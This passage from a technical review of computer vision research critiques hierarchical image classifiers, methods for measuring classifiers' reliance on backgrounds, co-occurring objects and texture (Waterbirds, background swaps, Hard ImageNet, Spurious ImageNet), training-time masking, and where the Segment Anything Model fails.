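Park and colleagues tested the design on FGVC-Aircraft, which labels each plane by maker, family and model. In the table, "merged" is a version that combines fine and coarse features from different stages.

| Order of labels | Losses | Full path | Maker | Family | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse to fine | Cross-entropy | 82.0% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 84.1% |
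| Merged | Cross-entropy | 81.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 84.6% |
| Fine to coarse | Cross-entropy | 82.7% | 94.3% | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| Fine to coarse | Tree-path | 82.5% | 94.3% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Fine to coarse | Both | 83.7% | 95.0% | 91.4% | 85.3% |

Using both losses gave the best result at every level. Two other methods of encouraging consistency, each used in place of the Kullback–Leibler loss, reached full-path accuracies of 82.2% and 82.9%.

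The order of the labels made little difference. Fine-to-coarse scored 0.65 percentage points higher than coarse-to-fine, or about 22 of the 3,333 test photographs. With only one result for each version, a gap that small could be chance.

A plain vision transformer with a head for each level scored 72.1%. H-CAST scored almost ten points higher even with the labels in the "wrong" order, so most of its lead must come from something other than the order. The superpixels and the merging of segments are the most likely sources.

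### A wing is part of a bird, but a hummingbird is a kind of bird

H-CAST matches two hierarchies. Its segments form a part-of hierarchy, in which wings and beaks combine into a bird. Its labels form a kind-of hierarchy, in which hummingbirds and ducks are both birds. Park and colleagues present it as a new insight that fine segments suit fine labels and coarse segments suit coarse ones.

Telling similar species apart often requires small details. Two species of hummingbird, for example, may differ only in the beak. But this depends on what those species look like and doesn't follow from the taxonomy. A hummingbird is a kind of bird, not a part of one, so "bird" and "hummingbird" apply to exactly the same region of the photograph.

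A coarse label can also require a smaller part of the object than a fine label does. A single feather is enough to identify something as a bird but rarely enough to identify the species. Aircraft from one family may differ mainly in length, so telling them apart requires a view of the whole plane. Taller taxonomies also pose a problem, because if "bird" is already matched to the whole bird, there is no larger part of the object to match to "animal", and merging more segments can only add background.

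The aircraft experiments directly test the match between label level and segment size, because the coarse-to-fine version pairs coarse labels with small segments and fine labels with large ones. If the pairing mattered much, reversing it should have hurt performance more. The result gives the idea little support, though it doesn't refute it for birds or other objects.

Park and colleagues also show attention maps, which display how strongly the class token draws on each segment. For one snake, attention covers the head and parts of the body at the fine stage and the whole body at the later, coarse stage. Some of this widening occurs because the coarse stage has fewer, larger segments. The average segment covers about 3% of the image when there are 32 and 12.5% when there are 8, so attention to even one segment covers a larger area at the coarse stage.

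The segmentation results are more favourable. The test compared H-CAST's last eight segments with hand-drawn outlines from ImageNet-S, using a separate model, OVSeg, to name the segments. It measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. H-CAST scored higher than CAST on Living-17, Non-living-26 and Entity-13, but not on Entity-30. The number of photographs with outlines ranged from 381 for Living-17 to 1,463 for Entity-13.

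One would expect this if coarse labels helped the network assemble whole objects. But CAST was trained only on fine labels, so the extra labels could have helped wherever they entered the network. Good outlines also don't guarantee that the classifier uses the right segment.

Another comparison matched photographs to the images with the most similar features. For an Italian greyhound, the plain transformer's closest match at the fine level was a person in a black uniform. For two llamas in a field, it was two oxen in a similar field. H-CAST matched the greyhound to dogs of the same breed and the llamas to other llamas. The examples are informative about the plain transformer, but they favour H-CAST because they come from photographs that H-CAST had labelled correctly.

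These weaknesses don't undermine the more modest aim of basing both labels on the same object, because that aim doesn't require the coarse label to use a larger region than the fine one.

### Training with labels at mixed levels

H-CAST's training assumes that every photograph has a label at every level. In practice, someone may label a distant bird just "bird" and a close-up "bald eagle". *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* tests what happens when the finer labels are often missing.

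The researchers reorganised part of ImageNet into three levels with 20, 127 and 505 classes. They ran CLIP on the training images to decide which labels to remove. Every image kept its broadest label, but it kept the middle label only if CLIP predicted that level correctly, and the finest only if CLIP predicted both the middle and finest levels correctly. The researchers then removed more middle labels. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-F, 32.6% of the images have all three labels and 39.4% have only the broadest. They made iNat21-mini-F in the same way with BioCLIP.

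The missing labels only partly reflect how hard a photograph is to identify. BioCLIP is good at naming species but worse at naming families and orders, so a clear photograph could lose its species label because BioCLIP got the family wrong.

H-CAST's full-path accuracy fell from about 76.5% to 57.6% on the ImageNet data and from 64.9% to 25.6% on iNat21-mini. The paper also reports a fall from 84.9% to 45.1% on CUB, but 84.9% is the species accuracy in the original H-CAST results, where full-path accuracy was 83.3%.

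The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, a language model that accepts images describes each training photograph, and the classifier learns to match its image features to the description. Phrases in the descriptions, such as "short legs", can apply at several levels of the taxonomy. In the second, the classifier fills in missing labels with its own predictions and learns to give similar features to images whose labels match at every level.

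| Full-path accuracy | ImageNet-F | iNat21-mini-F |
|---|---|---|
| HRN | 37.8% | 17.0% |
| H-CAST | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| H-CAST with descriptions | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| Plain transformer with descriptions | 55.5% | 27.9% |
| Plain transformer with filled-in labels | 48.4% | 31.7% |

With the same descriptions, H-CAST beat the plain transformer by 7.7 points on ImageNet-F but only 1.9 on iNat21-mini-F. Its grouping of segments therefore still helps when labels are missing, but much less in telling 10,000 species apart.

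In the paper, a model can also stop at a coarse label. Under a consistency rule, it moves down the taxonomy until a label contradicts the one above it, while under a probability rule, it stops when its probability falls below 0.9. On ImageNet-F, H-CAST with descriptions reached the correct fine label for 63% of the images under the consistency rule and 48% under the probability rule.

The 63% is the model's full-path accuracy, because this rule never stops a path that is entirely correct. The rule also accepts wrong labels that agree with each other. A threshold of 0.9 is strict, and lowering it would let the model reach fine labels more often, both right and wrong. A fairer test would set the threshold so that both rules gave equally specific answers, then compare their mistakes.

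### Training the heat maps to agree

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach to visual consistency. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "has four legs", and then predicts the label from those scores. The paper's model, HIL-CBM, has one set of concepts for broad classes such as "dog" and another for narrow ones such as "border collie".

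Both sets use the same feature maps from a pretrained network. During training, HIL-CBM computes a Grad-CAM map for each set and penalises the squared difference between them:

$$L_{\text{vis}} = \lVert M_{\text{broad}} - M_{\text{narrow}} \rVert^2$$

Xie and colleagues' method later uses the tree-path loss to train its two classifiers together. The design doesn't require broad labels to use larger regions, so it avoids H-CAST's assumption about parts and kinds. It has only two levels of labels and leaves out those such as "animal" because they depend on properties like breathing, which are hard to see in a photograph.

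Each map in the penalty reflects the sum of all the concepts in its set, including those unrelated to the predicted label. The two maps can therefore agree on a region even when "dog" and "border collie" depend on different regions. Once a model has been trained to make its maps agree, their agreement is also no longer independent evidence that its labels depend on the same region.

Xie and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier models of this type, and explanations that people found clearer and more accurate. But people can prefer an explanation without knowing whether it describes what the model did. The concepts may also include the surroundings, because the researchers asked GPT-4 for things "most commonly seen around" each class as well as its important features. The list for "hummingbird" could easily include a feeder, and the penalty would be zero if both maps highlighted the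 feeder equally.

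## How is reliance on backgrounds, co-occurring objects and textures measured?

Researchers measure a classifier's reliance on a cue by changing the cue and checking whether the label changes. They can compare photographs with and without the cue, paste an object onto a new background, add noise to part of an image, or find photographs that contain only the cue. These methods can rank the same classifiers differently, because a classifier may use a cue even when it could label the image correctly without it.

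### Accuracy in the worst group

The simplest method sorts the test images into groups without changing the classifier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined birds from CUB-200-2011 with photographs of land and water, and the classifier labels each bird "waterbird" or "landbird". Most training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

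The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group $g$:

$$\min_g \frac{\text{correct}_g}{n_g}$$

Suppose a classifier gets the following results on 1,000 test images.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 40 | 80% |
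| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95% even though worst-group accuracy is 60%. A classifier that used only the background would still average 90% on these images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in a ResNet-50, which averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary training but only 60.0% in its worst group. It labelled all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised those exceptions while still using the background for new images. The researchers then trained the network to reduce its loss on whichever group had the highest loss, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

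CLIP also does worse on the unusual combinations, although it was not trained on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives its accuracy in each group.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's worst-group accuracy depends on the version of the model and the wording of the labels. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) measured 35.2% for a large CLIP model with basic prompts. Adding prompts that also named cues such as the setting raised it to 50.3%.

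To use this test, a researcher has to know the cue in advance and record whether each image contains it. A low score may also have causes other than the background. The smallest group contains few birds, and some species are harder to recognise than others. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group, most training methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy, even though the type of link between birds and backgrounds had not changed. A few wrong labels can also change the score noticeably in a group this small, and the paper reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

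### Swapping the background

A more controlled test shows the same object on different backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, using the WordNet tree. They then cut out the objects and made several versions of each test image:

- Mixed-Same puts the object on the background of another image from the same class, such as a bird on another bird's background.
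- Mixed-Rand uses the background of an image from a randomly chosen class.
- Only-FG puts the object on black.
- Only-BG-T covers the object with strips of its own background.

Their main measure, the background gap, is

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which could cause mistakes whatever the background. Both versions have these edges, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. The table shows results for five networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, ordered by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

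| ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |

The more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, so misleading backgrounds caused fewer errors. But they were also generally better at predicting the class from the background alone. They had learned more about both objects and backgrounds, and they gave the object more weight when the two disagreed. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier.

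Networks trained directly on the nine broad labels had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer labels would narrow the gap, since a garden background doesn't help tell a hummingbird from a sparrow. They trained networks on the same images with between 9 and 144 labels, and the network with the most labels had a gap only 2.3 points smaller than the one with the fewest. Using more training images also made almost no difference, and the researchers could not explain why ImageNet networks did so much better.

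They also report that one network needed the background to classify 35% of the images, meaning that it labelled them correctly in their original form but not with a random background. This figure probably overstates the network's dependence on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original images to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the new background still suited the object, and to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. The first drop is more than a third of the total, and rough edges or lost detail may account for much of it.

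Xiao and colleagues also measured the worst case by trying many backgrounds for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network return the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the network return "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, but most backgrounds were far less effective.

A misleading background also lowers accuracy more than a missing one. The network that scored 53.6% on random backgrounds scored 63.2% on black ones. But black backgrounds are unusual and may cause mistakes themselves. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reduces this problem by putting each object on plain black, plain white and random noise, so researchers can check whether the choice of neutral background affects the result.

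*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) ran an earlier version of the background-only test. It trained AlexNet on ImageNet pictures with the objects removed. The network then picked the correct label out of 1,000 for 14.41% of such pictures, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and its top five predictions included the correct label for 29.62%. It was much more accurate than human annotators, though unlike them it had been trained on a full set of backgrounds without objects.

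This result shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not how much an ordinary AlexNet uses that information when the object is present. Some of the 14.41% may also not come from the background. Xiao and colleagues note that the earlier study covered each object with a black rectangle, whose size and shape give clues about the object. In their nine-class data, a network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

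### Animals in unusual places

Pasted images look artificial, so other researchers have used real photographs with unusual backgrounds. Qizhou Wang, Yong Lin and colleagues created a dataset of these, CounterAnimal, to test CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). For each animal, the "common" set of photographs shows it against a typical background, such as snow for a polar bear, and the "counter" set shows it against a less typical one, such as grass. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of the polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass.

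The researchers used a CLIP model to choose pairs of backgrounds on which its accuracy differed. The dataset is therefore useful for finding CLIP's failures but unreliable for estimating how common they are. It also puts CLIP at a disadvantage in comparisons with other types of model, because the photographs were not selected to be difficult for those models.

A second problem is that the two sets can differ in more than background. A polar bear on grass may be in a zoo, closer to the camera and partly behind a fence. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by separating the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should have closed the gap. For two of the CLIP models, the gap stayed at about 10 and 6 percentage points. Most of their gap must come from something else, unless the separation left traces of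 the background.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking groups of related image parts, one group at a time, and measuring how much CLIP's output changes. A SAM-based tool then identifies whether the influential parts belong to the animal or the background. The paper attributes many of the CounterAnimal errors to unusual viewpoints, changes in size and confusion between similar species. It also compares 18 versions of CLIP on its own benchmark, COVAR, which varies these factors separately for each type of object.

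CLIP still seems to use backgrounds, because its accuracy on Waterbirds falls when the background changes. But CounterAnimal's accuracy gap also reflects other effects.

### Adding noise on and off the object

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) applies the noise test described earlier for the house finch to several networks, adding noise only to regions that annotators judged spurious:

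$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(s \odot z)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength. The mask $s$ is high in the spurious region and low elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The table shows the effect of covering part of the background with noise in photographs of the loggerhead, a sea turtle.

| | Original accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
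| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 46.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 30.8% |

All four networks lost at least 30 points. The newer ones lost less than ResNet-50, but they also started lower, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 65 photographs. A network may also handle noise poorly anywhere in the image. The test is more informative when the researcher adds the same amount of noise to the object and compares the two losses.

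The measure that makes this comparison is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Let $a_{\text{obj}}$ be accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

If accuracy is 0.80 with noise on the background and 0.60 with noise on the object, the difference is 0.20 and the average is 0.70. Two accuracies that average 0.70 can differ by at most 0.60, as 1.00 and 0.40 do, so the score is 0.20 divided by 0.60, or 0.33. Dividing by the largest possible difference makes it fairer to compare networks that differ in how well they tolerate noise. A negative score means that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object.

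In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) applied this test to 15 classes with especially strong spurious cues, including ski, balance beam, swimming cap and the space bar of a keyboard. They chose these classes because annotators had judged all five of each label's most important features to be spurious. Online workers then outlined the objects. For comparison, the researchers used RIVAL10, which contains images of more typical objects such as planes and cats.

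RFS was much lower for the 15 classes than for the typical objects, and often negative. Object size complicates the comparison, because a fixed total of noise is denser in a small region, while noise of a fixed density adds up to a larger total in a large one. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of noise. The difference between the datasets mostly remained, except for networks with a retrained last layer at low levels of fixed-total noise.

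They also removed the objects. In one version, they covered each object's whole bounding box with grey, which also hid its outline. The table gives results for four networks with their original 1,000 labels. "Share kept" is accuracy without the object divided by accuracy with it.

| | With the object | Object covered | Share kept | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 41.4% | 58% | −0.53 |
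| DenseNet-161 | 57.7% | 30.1% | 52% | −0.26 |
| ConViT | 79.9% | 60.0% | 75% | −0.12 |
| Swin | 80.6% | 60.0% | 74% | −0.01 |

On the typical objects, by contrast, covering the object left accuracies of 3% for the first two networks and 25% for the others.

VGG-16 and DenseNet are older convolutional networks, and ConViT and Swin are newer transformers. The newer networks rely less on the background according to the noise test but more according to the covering test, because they return the original label more often when the object is covered. These results are compatible because a network can become better both at inferring a swimming cap from a pool and a swimmer and at tolerating noise in the pool when the cap is visible.

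The covering test also doesn't let the network answer that the object is missing. A person forced to label a snowy slope with a grey box at the skier's feet would probably choose "ski" too. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in the network's probability for the original label, which fell less for the 15 classes than for typical objects.

The photographs may be part of the cause. Objects in the 15 classes are smaller and further from the centre than is typical. Standard preparation crops the edges off a photograph before a network classifies it, which sometimes removes the object completely. If a network learns from a picture labelled "hockey puck" with no puck in it, it can use only the ice, the sticks and the players.

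### Photographs of the cue without the object

The feeder photographs described earlier test a cue without altering any images. Neuhaus and colleagues extended the idea in Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. The photographs show, for example, graffiti without a freight car, water jets without a fireboat and US flags without a flagpole.

They found the features by taking apart the sum of products $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ behind each label's score. For each class, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which items in a collection differ, to regroup these products. The score then becomes

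$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where each $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of one pattern that varies among the class's training images. For hummingbirds, one pattern was the presence of a feeder. A person examined ten patterns for each of the 1,000 classes, at about 45 seconds per class. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 230 classes.

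To score a classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues compare the probability of "hummingbird" for real hummingbirds, $x^+$, with its probability for the feeder photographs, $x^-$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(p_k(x^+) > p_k(x^-)\big)$$

This score is the chance that a random hummingbird gets a higher probability than a random feeder. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means the classifier ranks them no better than chance. The table gives the average over all 100 features for two network designs with different training. The larger set of about 21,000 labels includes "bird feeder" and many other cues as separate classes.

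| | 1,000 labels | About 21,000 labels, then 1,000 | About 21,000 labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Using more labels helped a great deal, as expected if part of the problem is that the usual list has no label for a feeder, but it did not eliminate the problem. Two large models built on CLIP scored 0.912 and 0.919 after training on the 1,000 labels, no better than these ordinary networks.

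The study did not test AlexNet, and its comparison between older and newer networks is slightly uneven. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four networks misclassified it. One of the four, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberate tampering with images, scored only 0.630. Many of the photographs were selected partly because this network misclassified them, so a network with different weaknesses would score higher even if it had just as many.

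When the researchers subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious patterns from the same ResNet-50's scores, its average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. This is evidence that they had identified the right features.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also starts from learned features but keeps the object in the picture. It ranks the photographs of each class by how strongly they activate the features that annotators judged spurious, so that hummingbirds at feeders would come near the top and hummingbirds against the sky near the bottom. The spurious gap for a class is

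$$\text{accuracy on top-ranked images} - \text{accuracy on bottom-ranked images}$$

A class with a large gap in one model usually had a large gap in others too, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of the 89 models. This suggests that the training photographs, which most of the models share, determine many of the cues. Another possible reason is that the bottom-ranked photographs of some classes are simply harder to classify, for instance because the animal is far away.

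The study also compares each model's accuracy on the bottom-ranked images with the accuracy expected from its score on the top-ranked ones. If models that score 95% on the top images usually score 80% on the bottom ones, a model that scores 95% and 85% is five points better than expected. By this measure, CLIP became significantly less robust when researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's labels, even though its other layers stayed the same.

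*From What to How* (2025) found similar results when it tested how well several versions of CLIP separate real class images from spurious ones. The test included 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP resisted these cues better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with images that contained misleading written words. Moving from fixed labels to text therefore seems to reduce errors from spurious cues but introduce other kinds of error.

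Păduraru and colleagues looked for the cues that CLIP picks up when it learns ImageNet's labels. Since CLIP's lists for words and images are directly comparable, they could start each label's weights at the list for its name, train the last layer, and see which other words the weights had moved towards. For a concept $c$ with list $M(c)$, the score for label $k$ is

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{i}\, w_i \cdot M(c)$$

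The method first removes words that name a class or something closely related to one. A remaining concept scores highly if it matches label $k$ much better than the label it matches least. The method can find a cue even if no test photograph contains the cue without the object.

"Firemen" scored highly for "fire truck". To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 images of a peafowl, and the fine-tuned CLIP model labelled all of them correctly. When they generated 1,000 images of firemen and a peafowl, the model labelled 93.4% of them "fire truck" and only 5.3% "peafowl". However, an image generator that has to draw firemen may also add part of a fire engine or make the bird smaller, which could explain some of the drop. Real photographs would be more convincing, but it would be hard to find many of firemen with peafowl.

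### Texture against shape

A classifier can rely on the object itself but use different features of it than a person would. To test this, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture disagree for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

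People and networks sorted these images into sixteen broad categories. The researchers kept only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. The three later networks were more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet but chose shape less often. Training ResNet-50 on images with randomly swapped textures raised its shape bias to 81%, so the preference for texture depended on the training images as well as the network's design.

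Some later models are closer to people. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that chatbots that accept images often had a higher shape bias than their visual encoders. Changing only the wording of the question could move one model's shape bias from 49% to 72%, so a chatbot's score partly measures how it interprets the question.

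The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network can have a high shape bias even if it is bad at recognising shapes. Suppose one network gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others, and a second gives 5 shape answers, 3 texture answers and 92 others. The first has a shape bias of 25% and the second 62.5%, even though the first recognised four times as many shapes.

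It also doesn't mean that the network avoids spurious features. A zebra's stripes and an elephant's skin are properties of the animal, so they are core features. Relying on them can cause errors when the texture is hard to see, as in a drawing or a blurred photograph, but this is a different problem from relying on the grass behind the zebra. Shape can also be spurious, as when a network recognises hummingbirds by the outline of a feeder.

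### Removing one cue at a time

Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues is a poor way to measure how much a network relies on either. Instead, they suppress shape, texture or colour and measure how much accuracy falls. For example, converting an image to greyscale removes colour, smoothing it removes fine texture but keeps strong edges, and shuffling tiles of it breaks up the overall shape but keeps the small details within each tile.

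Experiments showed that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a paw, and less on texture. Newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, and newer training methods reduced the reliance on local shape. The results also varied by field: networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images more heavily on texture.

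The two experiments can disagree even if both are accurate, because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds 1.0 to the score for "cat" when it detects a cat's shape and 1.2 when it detects a cat's fur, and treats elephants the same way. It will always output "elephant" for an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, so its shape bias is zero. But if smoothing removes the fur from an ordinary cat photograph, the shape alone still gives "cat" the highest score, and the fur alone is also enough if the shape is removed. The suppression test would therefore show no strong reliance on either cue, while the conflict test would show a complete preference for texture.

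Style transfer spreads the elephant's skin over the whole picture, including the background, and can distort the cat's outline. The texture cue may therefore be stronger than in any real photograph, and the shape cue weaker. With suppression, it is hard to remove exactly one cue. Smoothing can blur whiskers as well as fur, and shuffling creates new edges where the tiles meet. A network may also fail on such images just because its training data contained none like them.

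There is still good evidence that convolutional networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape when the two conflict. This does not imply that they recognise objects mainly by texture, and the suppression results are evidence against that stronger claim. Neither experiment shows how much a network relies on backgrounds or other objects.

### Masking during training

Most remedies for spurious features need extra information, such as the group of each training image or an outline of the object. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) needs only the usual labels. It makes the network discard most of the image before classifying it, which is intended to leave the most dependable parts.

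AIM adds a second pathway to a convolutional network. At several stages, a small extra network looks at the features and decides which positions to keep. Its output is a mask $B$ of ones and zeros, which multiplies the processed features $T$:

$$O = T \odot B$$

A zero in the mask removes all features at that position. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so AIM uses a standard approximation, Gumbel-softmax, to let training adjust the mask. The pathway then enlarges the masked features from the later, coarser stages and adds them to those from the earlier, finer stages, and the final classifier receives only these combined features.

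On the datasets with the strongest spurious cues, a penalty also controls how much of the image the mask keeps. The penalty is $(r-\tau)^2$, where $r$ is the share of positions kept and $\tau$ is the target share. The target starts at 100% and gradually falls to 25% or 35%, so the network learns to classify images from fewer positions.

Alshami and colleagues tested four versions of AIM on ConvNeXt-tiny, a small modern convolutional network. In TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs, each species has a typical background during training but not during testing. In "Waterbirds 100%", all training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy for the other datasets. The last two columns give the share of the Grad-CAM heat map that falls on the object. Each AIM column shows the lowest and highest results of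 the four versions.

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, AIM | Heat on object, original | Heat on object, AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds 95% | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% | 68.3% | 63.0–77.1% |
| Waterbirds 100% | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% | 57.2% | 57.2–68.5% |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5% | 71.0–77.4% | 74.4% | 72.6–85.0% |
| Hard ImageNet | 96.2% | 96.8–97.3% | 36.6% | 33.2–40.1% |

Every version improved accuracy on every dataset, by 34 to 39 points on Waterbirds 100%. The Waterbirds result is surprising because the training images contain no exceptions to the link between bird and background, so the network can't learn from the labels alone which of the two to use. A patch of water would also fit inside the mask as easily as a bird. The network may rely on the bird because it was first trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird classes.

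The heat maps fit the explanation less well. On Waterbirds 95%, one version raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7% while the share of heat on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. On Hard ImageNet, the version with the highest accuracy had the lowest share of heat on the object. Either the heat maps are too crude to show the change, or something other than attention to the object caused some of the gain. The added pathway could be one such cause, because the main comparison is with the original network, not with a version that has the pathway but no masks.

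Alshami and colleagues describe the masks as a direct view of what causes the network's decision. A mask guarantees that the features at discarded positions have no further effect on the decision. But the features at the remaining positions also reflect their surroundings, as the cells of a Grad-CAM map do, so a mask that keeps only the bird can still let through some information about the water.

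## Where does the Segment Anything Model generalise poorly?

SAM does worst on objects with dense, thin branches, such as the blood vessels of the retina, and on objects that look like their surroundings. SAM 3, which accepts words as prompts, may also find an object under one name but miss it under another.

The original SAM outlines objects without labelling them, so it cannot mislabel a feeder as a hummingbird. It can only err by drawing the outline in the wrong place, such as around both the bird and the feeder. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes the idea behind SAM as learning the concept of an object, which should let it segment any object that someone points out. Because SAM has no labels to link to a background, researchers look for properties of the object or image that correlate with bad outlines.

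### From a click to three masks

SAM has three parts. The image encoder, a vision transformer, turns the photograph into a grid of features. The prompt encoder turns a click or a box into a list of numbers that represents its position. The mask decoder combines these outputs and gives each point in the image a probability of belonging to the object, and the points with high probabilities form the mask. The image encoder runs only once per photograph, and each new click then takes about 50 milliseconds.

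A click on a hummingbird's wing could refer to a feather, the wing or the whole bird. Mintun and colleagues found that a model with one output would average these possibilities, so SAM returns three masks, which often show a whole, a part and a subpart. For each training example, the model learns only from the mask with the lowest error, which lets the three outputs specialise.

SAM ranks its masks by their estimated intersection over union (IoU) with the correct mask, the overlap measure used earlier for H-CAST's segments. For a predicted mask $A$ and a correct mask $B$, it is

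$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a hummingbird covers 100 pixels and SAM's mask covers 120. If they share 80 pixels, they cover 140 in total, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 80/140, or 0.57. A perfect 20-pixel mask of the wing would score only 0.20 if the tester wanted the whole bird. A low score can therefore mean that SAM accurately outlined a different object from the one the tester wanted. To reduce this problem, some researchers give SAM several clicks or a box, and score the best of its three masks.

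### Does SAM follow texture or shape?

Researchers dispute whether classifiers rely on texture or shape, and a similar question arises for SAM. In *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) blended pairs of images to create two competing outlines. In one image, they filled a bear's silhouette with one pattern, such as stripes, and the background with another, such as a checkerboard. Both patterns alternate rapidly between colours, so the bear's edge has no clear colour contrast. In the other image, they drew a cat's outline with the same texture on both sides.

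SAM's masks mostly followed changes in texture. In one image, people can easily see a bird, but SAM outlined an aeroplane that differed from its background only in texture. The bird's outline still affected the mask where the two overlapped. When an image contained only the texture cue, SAM's mask was almost as good as its mask of the original photograph. The mask was worse when the image contained only the drawn boundary. The paper shows examples but gives no scores, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

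This experiment compares an edge marked by a change of texture with an edge marked by a line, and SAM tends to follow the change of texture. It doesn't show that SAM ignores shape, because the aeroplane has a shape too. The tendency is sensible for photographs, where a line across a uniform surface is often just a crack or a drawing.

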